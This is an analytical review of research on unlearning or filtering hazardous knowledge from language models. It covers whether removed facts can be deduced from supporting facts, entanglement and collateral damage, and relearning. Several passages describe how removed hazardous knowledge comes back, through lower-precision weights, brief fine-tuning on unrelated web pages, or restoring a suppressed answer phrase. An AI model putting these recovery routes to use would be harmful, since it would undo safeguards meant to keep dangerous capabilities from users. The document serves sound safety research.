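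Qian and colleagues compared six forms of reasoning, including chains of facts, elimination of alternatives and working back from a false consequence. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the task-vector method of unlearning reduced accuracy by 63.5% on chain questions, but by only 27.6% on questions that required working back from a false consequence. Some methods even raised accuracy on certain forms of question. A developer who tested only direct questions and simple chains could easily and wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten a fact.

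These results are weaker evidence of deduction than they seem. A model that names the right continent for Louis Joseph may have used a fact about his citizenship that unlearning failed to remove. It may also have learned separately that he was European, or guessed, since there are few continents. Qian and colleagues found that storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which adds no information, brought back 85.7% of the direct answers and 88.5% of the multi-step answers that one method had removed from Llama. That model still had most of the facts, so it could have given those answers without deducing them.

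### Finding and cutting the paths

A developer could also try to remove the supporting facts from which a model might deduce a removed fact. Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this on two larger models, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, using relationships between characters in the Harry Potter books. For example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

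The method starts from one of the target's entities and queries the model for related facts, then for facts related to those, until it reaches the other entity. It also searches the model's intermediate layers for names missing from its answer. This step raised the number of verified supporting paths from 828 to 1,376 on Gemma and from 2,218 to 2,618 on Qwen. Another language model checks whether each path supports the target. The method then chooses a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path it found. A link has more weight if the model is confident of it, on the assumption that such knowledge is worth keeping.

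Wang, Niu and colleagues compared unlearning 100 targets alone, with all the supporting facts they had found, and with only the facts in the cut. The first figure in each cell of the table below is how far the supporting paths weakened, where 1 means completely. The second is the share of answers about other nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Model and unlearning method | Targets only | Targets and all supporting facts | Targets and cut |
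|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.963 / 0.707 | 0.926 / 0.745 |
| Qwen, NPO with retained examples | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.690 / 0.905 |
| Gemma, NPO with retained examples | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

Removing all the supporting facts with gradient ascent erased all of Gemma's nearby knowledge and reduced its score on a general reasoning test to zero. The cut avoided this collapse, but the damage to nearby knowledge depended on the model. Across the five unlearning methods tested on Qwen, the cut changed between 11% and 26% of answers about nearby facts, compared with 5% to 15% for unlearning the targets alone. On Gemma, the cut did little extra harm, and with three of the methods the model retained slightly more nearby knowledge than before, but the paths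 also weakened much less than on Qwen.

Cutting helps, but the loss of nearby facts may be acceptable for Harry Potter and less so for biology, where medical researchers need those facts. Cutting also gets harder as the number of targets grows. On Qwen, the average score for weakened paths fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang, Niu and colleagues think this may be partly because their search found fewer of the paths to the additional targets. A developer would want to remove far more than 200 facts from a hazardous field.

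With Qwen, three of the five methods scored about 0.8, which is surprisingly high given that the researchers set out to remove only the targets and not the facts supporting them. They had picked the 100 targets with the most supporting paths, and because the characters are closely related, some targets probably support others. Facts in a hazardous field may support one another in the same way. If so, removing a whole topic would also remove many of the paths to its individual facts, and studies that remove one fact at a time would make removal look harder than it is.

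### An illustration of how routes add up

A simple calculation shows why extra paths could matter so much. Suppose a removed fact has $k$ separate two-step paths leading to it, and each link survives unlearning with probability $p$. A path survives only if both of its links do, which has probability $p^2$. The chance that at least one path survives is then

$$1 - (1 - p^2)^k.$$

| Chance that each link survives | 1 path | 5 paths | 30 paths |
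|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 18% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

The illustration uses invented probabilities, but 30 paths is plausible. Wang, Niu and colleagues searched their reference graph and found 2,794 supporting paths on Gemma and 3,197 on Qwen, or about 28 and 32 per target. If a broader model has more paths to the same fact, a developer has to remove a larger share of the links to get the same protection, which is the simplest form of the many-routes position.

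The formula assumes that the paths survive or fail independently, but real paths often share links. If all five paths begin with the same link, the chance that at least one survives at $p = 0.5$ is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5^5)$, or about 48% instead of 76%. The developer can then break every path by removing that one link, which is a minimum cut. The formula doesn't account for this kind of targeted removal because it assumes links are removed at random.

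It also assumes that a surviving path is as good as the fact itself. If someone has only an even chance of combining a surviving path's two links correctly, the figure for five paths falls from 76% to about 49%. These failures may not be independent either, because a model that can't combine one pair of facts may well have the same trouble with the next.

The most important number, $k$, can be zero. In the dataset by Wu and colleagues, for example, Sloane Lee was born in 1908, which no amount of family history implies. No rules lead to any of the dataset's 300 biographical facts, and all 55 targets were family relationships. Wei and colleagues likewise sought targets with a rich network of related facts. These choices were sensible for studying deduction, but they mean we can't use the results to estimate what share of facts in general a model could deduce, let alone what share of hazardous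 ones.

### From a fact to a capability

Facts about people, buildings and fictional families are also very different from facts about weapons. A hazardous capability involves following a procedure, judging whether it's working and having the practical skill to fix it when it isn't. Straightening a bicycle wheel is a harmless comparison. Spokes connect the hub to the rim, and tightening a spoke pulls the rim towards the side of the hub where that spoke is attached. A model could deduce from these facts that tightening a spoke on the right corrects a wobble to the left. It couldn't deduce how far to turn the spoke on a particular wheel, or when an old rim is too bent to keep adjusting. A mechanic learns those things by doing the job, and it's not obvious how a knowledge graph would represent them.

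None of these studies tests procedural knowledge. Qian and colleagues limit their conclusions to explicit facts and the reasoning that connects them. Dahal and colleagues say their benchmark leaves out more complex reasoning and reasoning across fields, which Barez and colleagues expect to produce dangerous capabilities.

One surviving path is enough to recover a fact, but a procedure may need all its steps. With the same invented numbers, $p = 0.5$ and five paths to each removed fact, the chance of recovering all ten removed facts that a task depends on is $0.763^{10}$, or about 7%. With ten paths to each fact, it rises to 56%. On these assumptions, a capability is much better protected than a single fact, but the protection shrinks quickly as the number of paths grows. A person who already has some of the steps needs less from the model, and some steps may have substitutes. On the other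 hand, a person who recovers nine steps and guesses the tenth may have nothing useful.

The recovery of a fictional family tree doesn't show that removing hazardous knowledge is futile. But the practical parts of a capability, which are the hardest to deduce, may also be the hardest to learn from text, so filtering or unlearning may not be what keeps users from getting them.

### Model size and breadth

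In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the larger models did better, in many cases keeping around a tenth more of their other facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger model better captures how facts relate, so removing one fact more naturally removes its supporting facts too. The many-routes position would predict the opposite. But the models also came from different developers and differed in age and training, and the largest had only 8 billion parameters.

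Qian and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because two of their models belong to the same Qwen3 family. On direct questions, the 32-billion-parameter model forgot better than the 14-billion-parameter model with three of the six unlearning methods and worse with the other three. On chain questions, it forgot better with four methods and worse with two. The differences between methods were much larger than any consistent effect of size.

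None of these studies varies the breadth of a model's knowledge. Wu and colleagues taught every model the same 700 facts, so the larger ones had no additional knowledge of the invented families to draw on. A check by Wei and colleagues comes closest to testing breadth. They changed how confident a model had to be before a link counted. When they included less certain links, the judge had more supporting links and could infer more of the removed facts. That agrees with the many-routes position, but the check varied what the judge could see in one model, not how much the model had learned.

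The evidence favours the many-routes position in that well-connected facts can often be deduced from what remains when a developer removes only the facts themselves. It doesn't favour the claim that this gets easier as models grow, and the narrow-removal position remains plausible where the hazardous details are particulars that no other facts imply. Whether a developer can also remove the supporting facts without harming the model's knowledge of the surrounding science depends partly on how entangled the two are inside the network.

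## Does shared internal structure make narrow removal harder?

Two topics can be entangled in a model even if neither implies anything about the other. Nobody could work out the rules of draughts from the rules of chess, but a language model may use many of the same weights for both, because both games involve a board, turns and captures. If a developer changes those weights to make the model unlearn chess, it may get worse at draughts too. Conversely, two facts about the Ross family can together imply a third even if a model stores them in completely separate weights.

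In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for entanglement among facts with almost no logical connection, using personal details in emails from the energy company Enron. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the details and then had it unlearn 20% of them. Before unlearning, the model gave the right detail 14.5% of the time. One form of gradient ascent cut this to 0.2% for the targeted details and to 0.4% for the other 80%, which the researchers hadn't tried to remove.

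They then checked what predicted how thoroughly the model forgot each untargeted detail. Closeness in the network of who emailed whom didn't predict it at all (a correlation of −0.05), and similarity of internal activations predicted it only weakly (0.36 at best). The best predictor, at 0.73, was similarity of gradients. A fact's gradient is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly raises the model's error on that fact. If unlearning takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient $g_j$ of a targeted fact, the error on another fact changes by about

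$$\eta \, g_i \cdot g_j,$$

where $g_i$ is the other fact's gradient. Facts with similar gradients therefore disappear together, whatever they are about. This makes the strong correlation less surprising than it looks, since it follows almost directly from how gradient ascent works. The questions also shared one template, so the model may partly have learned to stop answering questions of that form.

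Spillover of this kind is mainly a problem for unlearning, which edits weights that may serve several purposes. A filtered model loses related knowledge only if the filter removes text that contains it. Damage from unlearning is therefore only indirect evidence against the narrow-removal position, which relies on filtering.

### A controlled test

Researchers had long suspected that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging, but earlier tests varied the data or the unlearning method, not the model. In September 2026, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt varied the model in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up about 3.7% of the text. All six had the same design and training text but differed in how much of their training used selective gradient masking,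 which steers what a model learns about biology into a small set of weights. That share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

To see whether this had separated biology from other subjects, the researchers ran passages through each model and averaged each passage's final-layer activations into a single point. Each subject area then formed a cloud of points, and they compared the clouds in three ways:

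- The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within each cloud with the gap between the clouds. A lower score means more separation.
- Maximum mean discrepancy re-expresses the points so that a cloud's average reflects its shape as well as its centre, then takes the squared distance between the two averages. A higher value means more separation.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and averages how far the points would have to move along each line to turn one cloud into the other. Here too, higher means more separate.

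All three showed biology separating from the rest as the share of masking rose, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model: RMU, a version of gradient ascent that concentrates on the words the model predicts most confidently, and weight divergence regularisation, which keeps training the model on other subjects while pushing its weights away from their starting values. They compared the damage at equal forgetting, when the model's error on biology text had risen by 0.4. At that point, the typical probability it gives to the correct next word has fallen by about a third.

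At that point, gradient ascent and RMU had done about four times as much damage to non-biology text in the most entangled model as in the most separated ones. With weight divergence regularisation, the ratio was only 1.3, and the error bars overlapped. RMU did so little damage that the fourfold difference may not matter much in practice.

Medicine, chemistry and earth science were a harder test, because they are close to biology and none of the methods used text about them to limit the damage. Gradient ascent again did roughly four times as much harm in the most entangled model. Weight divergence regularisation gave the same ordering, but with overlapping error bars, and RMU gave no clear ordering.

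This is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, although masking may also have changed the models in other ways. It is weaker evidence about the size of the problem for hazardous knowledge, because the models are very small and separating biology from history and geography is presumably much easier than separating dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The experiment also gives some support for narrow removal, because it shows that a developer who can label the relevant text can train a model with less entanglement between topics.

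### Connections inside the removed topic

Shah, Hu and Le (2025) found in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* that whether facts with more connections are harder to remove depends on the unlearning method. The study covers four models, from 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, and two topics, the Harry Potter books and US senators from 2000 to 2010.

They built a graph for each topic by linking names that appear together, in a chapter of the books or in Wikipedia's articles on the senators. A prompt's entanglement score depends on the names in it:

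$$\text{score} = \sum_n \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\text{hops}(n)},$$

where $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt mentions a name and $\text{hops}(n)$ is that name's distance in the graph from the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions Harry once, along with someone two links away from any central character, scores $1 + 0.85^2$, or about 1.72. The score describes the source text and the prompt's wording, so it is a stand-in for what happens inside the model.

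Before unlearning, the models were more likely to recall facts with higher scores, with average correlations between +0.39 and +0.51. Shah and colleagues then used two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to continue text it should forget with something generic. It weakened the correlations to between +0.16 and +0.33. The other method, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other answers, reversed the relation. Afterwards, the models were less likely to recall better-connected facts than other facts, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25 for every combination of model and topic.

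The reversed correlations are weak, accounting for only 2% to 6% of the variation in recall, but even a correlation of zero would count against the claim that connections always protect a fact. The facts and their connections were the same under both methods, so if the claim were true, the connections would have protected the facts under both.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares weights with many other facts the developer is removing. Gradient ascent changes those weights once for each connected fact, so the damage accumulates. WHP changes the model's answers but may leave the route to the fact largely intact.

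If that's right, connections among facts on the removal list help the developer, because removing one fact weakens the others, while connections to facts outside the list cause collateral damage. Wybitul and colleagues varied the second kind, so the two results are compatible. A hazardous topic whose facts are closely connected to each other but only loosely connected to the rest of biology might be fairly easy to remove.

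Shah and colleagues also tried to show that the connections cause the effect, by rewriting prompts to mention more or fewer names. Adding names to low-scoring prompts raised recall from 0.11 to 0.69 under WHP and lowered it from 0.13 to 0.04 under gradient ascent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding names changes the clues in the prompt but not the fact's place in the model. A model that has learned to break down around certain names would also do worse when a prompt contains more of them, much as the models tested by Ling and colleagues produced gibberish after a preface that mentioned biosecurity. One result also counts against their explanation. Phrasing a question as if it came from an authority gave the highest average scores, yet under gradient ascent it raised recall in all eight cases, by 5 to 17 percentage points.

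Model size had no consistent effect. For Harry Potter, the authoritative phrasing recovered relatively less from larger models under both methods. For the senators, it recovered more from larger models under WHP, but there was almost no trend under gradient ascent. Each comparison includes only four models. The table shows, in percentage points, how much unlearning reduced correct answers to plain questions.

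| Model | Harry Potter, WHP | Harry Potter, gradient ascent | Senators, WHP | Senators, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 27 | 34 | 30 | 34 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 22 | 37 | 29 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19 | 42 | 8 | 32 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 18 | 41 | 5 | 27 |

WHP removed less from the larger models on both topics, as expected under the many-routes position. Gradient ascent removed more from the larger models on Harry Potter but somewhat less on the senators. A researcher who tried only WHP might well have concluded that knowledge is harder to remove from larger models.

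### How far the damage spreads

Most evaluations of unlearning test the removed topic and general knowledge, using an exam such as MMLU for the latter, but cover little in between. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of unlearning across that middle range. They drew 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions and ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each one. They then used a language model to write about 353,000 questions from those articles. Articles near the top of a ranking cover closely related subjects, while those in the bottom half are essentially unrelated to the topic and include lists of films.

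For a removed topic $c$, the ripple effect at distance $x$ is

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c') \mid d(c, c') = x\,\right],$$

where $U$ is accuracy, $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ is the unlearned one and $c'$ is any topic at that distance. In words, it is the average accuracy lost on topics that far from the target.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All of them did the most damage to topics near the target, but the damage spread further with some methods than with others. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that is ignorant of the topic, accuracy recovered smoothly as topics became more distant from the target. With gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget domain with ordinary training on the retain domain, accuracy stayed well below its original level even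 on distant topics. The same was true of TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. Deduction can't explain all of the damage, since it reaches topics with no logical link to the target.

The models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on the nearest RippleBench questions, even when both concerned the same topic. Rinberg and colleagues infer that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concept largely intact. But WMDP tests specialist knowledge, while the RippleBench questions come from encyclopaedia articles. A model that had lost the specialist details and kept the encyclopaedia-level facts would show the same gap, and that is what a developer wants from narrow removal. We can't tell from accuracy scores which explanation is correct.

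### What an average score hides

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from mixture-of-experts models by moving it into parts they could delete. These models contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. The researchers added eight new experts to each mixture-of-experts layer, trained the model so that hazardous knowledge collected in the new experts, and deleted them. They then applied RMU lightly to remove the hazardous knowledge that remained.

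On Qwen3.5, with 35 billion parameters, this cut the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. The overall MMLU score fell less, from 82.4% to 77.2%, but most of that loss came from ten biology and health subjects, as it did for the other two models.

| Model | Biology and health, before | After | All other subjects, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9% | 66.9% | 81.7% | 79.0% |
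| Intern-S2 | 88.7% | 68.2% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5% | 59.8% | 73.1% | 70.3% |

These ten subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions and account for 57% to 75% of the drop. A fall of 20 points on 15% of an exam lowers the overall score by only 3 points, so the overall score understates a loss that a biologist would notice at once. When the researchers removed cybersecurity knowledge, accuracy on four neighbouring computer science subjects fell by 15 to 23 points, but those subjects make up only 3% of the exam.

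Jin and colleagues also tried the RMU cleanup by itself, without moving or deleting anything. On Intern-S2 it lowered the WMDP biology score to 33.3%, compared with 29.6% for the full procedure, and left biology and health at 85.8%. By these scores, RMU alone removed nearly as much as the full procedure and did hardly any damage to neighbouring subjects. But much more of the removed knowledge came back when the researchers trained that version further, so it may have spared those subjects only because it hadn't removed much.

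That would suggest that hazardous knowledge can't be removed thoroughly without damaging related knowledge. Another possible explanation for the damage, besides entanglement, is that the new experts also absorbed the ordinary biology in the hazardous texts. To preserve other knowledge, Jin and colleagues used general educational text from the web, with no special emphasis on biology. The extra general biology that protected O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models might have prevented some of the damage, although those models were much smaller and had never learned the hazardous text.

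### An impossibility result for image models

Image generators have a similar problem. After a developer trains a model to unlearn "horse", the model may still draw one when someone asks for a jockey at a racetrack. Stronger methods prevent this but also damage the model's ability to draw donkeys. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that no method can avoid this tradeoff when concepts overlap, and prove a version of the claim.

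Their condition concerns the model's internal activations. The prompts that produce pictures of horses give rise to a certain region of activations, and the prompts for donkeys give rise to another. The overlap $\kappa$ is the fraction of the target's region that the regions of other concepts also cover. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target after unlearning. Let $\gamma$ be the limit a developer sets on how far unlearning may move the activations for other concepts, on average. Then

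$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa(1 - \varepsilon)}{L},$$

where $L$ measures how sensitive the pictures are to a change in activations.

The proof assumes that the chance of a horse appearing can't change abruptly when the activations change only slightly. It also assumes that successful erasure moves every activation in the horse region by at least some minimum distance. Erasing horses therefore moves that whole region, including any part shared with donkeys. If there is any overlap, a developer can't erase a concept perfectly without affecting others. The estimated overlap is 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles, so the minimum disturbance from erasing dogs completely would be about 3.3 times that from erasing castles, if $L$ is the same for both.

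This conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem sets a minimum on how much the activations move, but a model whose donkey activations have moved might still draw good donkeys. The proof also needs an assumption about how the prompts for other concepts are distributed. If horses overlapped only with donkeys, the activations for prompts about castles or cars might not move at all, and the average disturbance could be very small. The theorem doesn't cover a separate filter that checks finished pictures for horses, since such a filter doesn't change the activations.

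Wang and colleagues tested thirteen removal methods on five targets. On average, none both kept the target out of more than 90% of the pictures requested by name and preserved more than 80% of its neighbours. The most thorough method, STEREO, kept the target out of 99.8% of those pictures but preserved only 18% of neighbours. It preserved a smaller share as overlap rose, from 32% for castles to 2% for dogs.

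The choice of neighbours makes that trend hard to interpret. The neighbours of "dog" include puppies and labradors, and those of "horse" include foals and mares. A puppy is a dog, so a method that erases dogs should erase puppies too. Some of what the study counts as collateral damage is therefore correct erasure, probably most often where overlap is highest. When the researchers added five more targets and tested four methods on them, average preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

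Applying the result to language models would take further work. Wang and colleagues tested only objects, not harmful content. Even on FLUX, an image model with a different design, they couldn't test the role of overlap, because unrelated concepts overlapped almost completely by their measure. For a language model, researchers would first have to define the region that a hazardous capability occupies. That is harder than deciding whether a picture contains a horse, because help with a procedure comes in degrees and can be spread over a long conversation. They would then have to measure the region's overlap with ordinary science and show that the result's assumptions hold.

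Even then, the theorem wouldn't cover filtering. It limits how closely an edited model can match the original, and a model trained from scratch on filtered data has no original to match.

### Entanglement and model size

The many-routes position would be much stronger if entanglement grew with model size, but there is little sign of that so far. Wybitul and colleagues tested only one size. Rinberg and colleagues found that ELM's pattern of damage was nearly identical on four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, which suggests that the method matters more than the model. In theory, entanglement could increase or decrease with size, because a larger model has more room to store topics separately but may also be better at finding structure that they share.

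The evidence on unlearning favours the many-routes position, because current methods often damage knowledge of the surrounding science, and those that spare it may not have removed much. The evidence on filtering leans towards the narrow-removal position, because training can separate topics and carefully replacing the lost text can protect knowledge of neighbouring ones. Entanglement makes removal harder, which may lead a developer to stop early and leave more supporting facts in place. It isn't itself an indirect route, because shared weights can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

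## What does the return of unlearned knowledge show?

Unlearning may only suppress a model's knowledge. So when an unlearned model regains what it lost after a little further training, it has not necessarily done what the many-routes position would predict and worked out the answers from what it still knew.

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the year the Eiffel Tower opened. Someone else then trains the model on a few pages about modern France that don't mention the tower, and the model goes back to answering "1889". The model may have inferred the date from two other facts, that the tower opened for a world's fair marking the centenary of the storming of the Bastille and that the Bastille fell in 1789. Alternatively, the date may never have left the weights, and the further training undid whatever was stopping the model from giving it. Both explanations would count against unlearning,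 but only the first would also count against filtering the training data.

### Telling rebuilding from suppression

Both explanations predict the same answer from the unlearned model, so its score can't show which is right. The useful comparison is with a model that was never trained on the date and is then given the same pages. If it also starts to answer "1889", the pages and some general knowledge were enough to produce the answer. If it doesn't, the unlearned model must have had something the other model lacked.

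Let $N$ again be the score of the model that never saw the facts, $N'$ its score after the further training, and $U'$ the unlearned model's score after the same training. Then $N' - N$ measures what the new text taught the model or helped it work out, and $U' - N'$ measures what was still in the unlearned model's weights. In an invented example, the further training raises the unlearned model's score from 27% to 62% and the other model's from 27% to 35%. New learning and rebuilding can then explain 8 points of the unlearned model's 35-point gain, and the other 27 came from suppressed knowledge.

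Because that second model is expensive to train, some researchers use invented facts, so that any ordinary model can serve as the one that never saw them. Others choose real facts that can't be inferred from anything else. Many earlier tests measured how quickly the knowledge returned, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that this speed is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly a model that never had the knowledge would learn it.

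### Related text that leaves out the answers

Early relearning tests often trained the model on the removed text itself, which could have taught it the facts again. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried leaving the answers out of the training text. They made a 7-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn Harry Potter, then trained it on passages from the removed text that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". Asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" before this further training and "Hermione Granger" after it.

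In a similar experiment, a smaller model regained the titles of books by invented authors after training on text about the same authors' other books. When the unlearning was light, the missing name or title came back in more than 70% of attempts in both experiments, but the rate fell as the unlearning went further. A title such as *Le Petit Sultan* doesn't follow from an author's other titles, so the model is unlikely to have rebuilt it from the training text.

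Hu and colleagues also tested hazardous knowledge, using background text that didn't contain the answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, another language model gave the original model's answers an average rating of 5.9. The average fell to 1.7 after gradient ascent and rose to 5.2 after the further training. Rebuilding is harder to rule out here, because the model might have worked out some of the answers from the background text and the biology it had kept. The researchers didn't give the same text to a model that had never learned the material. The ratings also reflect how relevant an answer looks rather than whether it is correct.

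Their test with copyrighted text gives stronger evidence. A model memorised an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned it, and then trained on general facts about the main characters. Afterwards, its completions of passages from the excerpt matched the original much more closely than they had just after unlearning, in some cases word for word. General facts about the characters aren't enough to reconstruct the exact wording of a page, which suggests that the model had retained some of the text.

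The researchers also studied the effect on a smaller scale, with lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had originally appeared seven times in each list, the model went back to writing "Mark" next in every trial. With three appearances it did so in 23% of trials, and with one it never did. The one-appearance case is a rough control for the possibility that the model writes "Mark" after "Anthony" just because both names are common. The results also suggest that unlearning is least effective against associations that appeared many times in the training data.

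Knowledge didn't return fully with every unlearning method. With RMU, multiple-choice accuracy came back easily, but Hu and colleagues couldn't get the model to complete sentences about the removed material. A model can therefore regain its test score without regaining the ability to explain the removed material, which matters if the concern is hazardous capability.

### Facts that can't be guessed from one another

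Deeb and Roger designed a test to rule out rebuilding. They began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has really removed that fact, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from what they would have been had the year been 1949. In symbols,

$$I(\theta_u; Y) = 0,$$

where $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model's weights, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one tells you about the other.

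Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so the researchers chose sets of facts in which knowing some doesn't help with the rest. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn a whole set, retrained it on most of those facts, and tested it on the remainder. The sets covered the dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, WMDP questions with little overlap, and the birth years of invented people.

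They gave the original model the same further training, so that practice with the question format would help both models equally. The result is a recovery rate,

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy after further training}}{\text{original model's accuracy after further training}}.$$

The rate was at least 88% for facts the model had learned in its original training. This held for all three unlearning methods (RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers), at settings that preserved most of the model's other knowledge.

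Most of the knowledge came back, but the 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much, because a model that only guesses would also have a rate well above zero. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a guesser's rate would be 25/60, or 42%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is roughly four-fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing.

The date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so the facts in the further training couldn't have supplied the held-back answers. If nothing else the model knew could supply them either, they must have been in the weights throughout. In a direct check using the invented birth years, a model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the held-back ones after the same training, not far above guessing.

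Real facts meet the condition less fully. A model that knows the World Health Organization is a United Nations agency can rule out any founding year before 1945, and such reasoning might recover a few answers. But it's hard to see how it could restore nearly all of a model's original score on hundreds of separate dates and details.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect known suppression. They trained one part of a model's network on invented birth years, then trained another part to conceal some of them. Further training raised the model's accuracy on the concealed years from 35% to 83%. In a separate experiment, they applied RMU so aggressively that the model's accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%. The dates of events could still be recovered, so the methods weren't failing simply because they had to spare the model's other knowledge.

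Gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35% only when the model had learned the invented birth years by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. Those rates are close to the result for the model that never saw the birth years, though RMU's rate was still high. Recently added facts may be easier to remove than facts from the original training. If so, the many experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous knowledge.

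A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the facts had been removed, since a model could suppress each one separately, in which case training on some wouldn't restore access to the others. The test also doesn't apply to capabilities. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which can't be divided into independent parts.

### Does the text have to be related?

In November 2024, Doshi and Cooper Stickland reported in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated text is enough to bring back unlearned knowledge. They trained unlearned models on ordinary web pages not selected for any topic. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU (a form of gradient ascent).

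| Model and method | Original | Unlearned | After training on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

The unlearned models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing because they often gave no usable answer. Part of the rise therefore comes from the models answering again, but that would only bring them to about 25%. A random sample of web pages could hardly have taught them the specialist material needed for the rest of the rise.

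Hu and colleagues had found a much smaller effect. In their experiment with names, training on gibberish brought back the missing pair in 9% of trials, and lists of women's names brought it back in 20%. They concluded that relearning works better when the text is related to the removed material.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026) challenges that conclusion. Its researchers noticed that an earlier benchmark had used more training on related text than on unrelated text. When they used equal amounts and compared the best results, related text lost most of its advantage. In tests on unlearned Harry Potter knowledge, even the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" worked about as well as text about Harry.

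They propose that the form of the sentences matters most. In their main experiment, a model unlearned facts about some invented authors, including the full name of one born in Kuwait City. They then trained it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. At one stage of unlearning with gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, even though they included the authors' names. Questions with the same wording about different authors quickly brought the missing names back. The full name of a writer from Taipei doesn't reveal the name of a writer from Kuwait City, so this is strong evidence that the names had been suppressed.

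The names seem to have returned because unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase that began each answer, "The full name of the author is", and had done less to the names themselves. When further training restored the phrase, the names returned too. The researchers then reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that there was no single phrase to suppress. After enough unlearning on the reworded questions, further training no longer brought the names back. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the other authors, scoring 0.31 on average instead of 0.16.

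Sentence form is a less convincing explanation for the benchmark results. The Harry Potter text, general text about wizards and the meaningless filler all scored 0.18 or 0.19 for similarity to the target questions, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the number of character changes needed to turn one sentence into another. These scores are too close together to explain much. The benchmark also measured recovery by overlap in wording with the original model's answers, so a model could have scored higher merely because it had stopped producing nonsense.

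In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result for unrelated text. They used a variant of RMU to make Zephyr unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity together, then trained it on a small amount of text from one of the two fields.

| Questions | Original | Unlearned | After biology text | After cybersecurity text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.9% | 26.8% | 59.0% | 58.1% |
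| Cybersecurity | 43.3% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 42.3% |

Training on cybersecurity text restored nearly as much of the model's biology knowledge as training on biology text did. The cybersecurity text can't have taught the model any biology, so the most likely explanation is that unlearning the two fields together suppressed both in the same way, and reversing the suppression for one largely reversed it for the other. But training on Wikipedia articles about other subjects didn't restore knowledge of either field.

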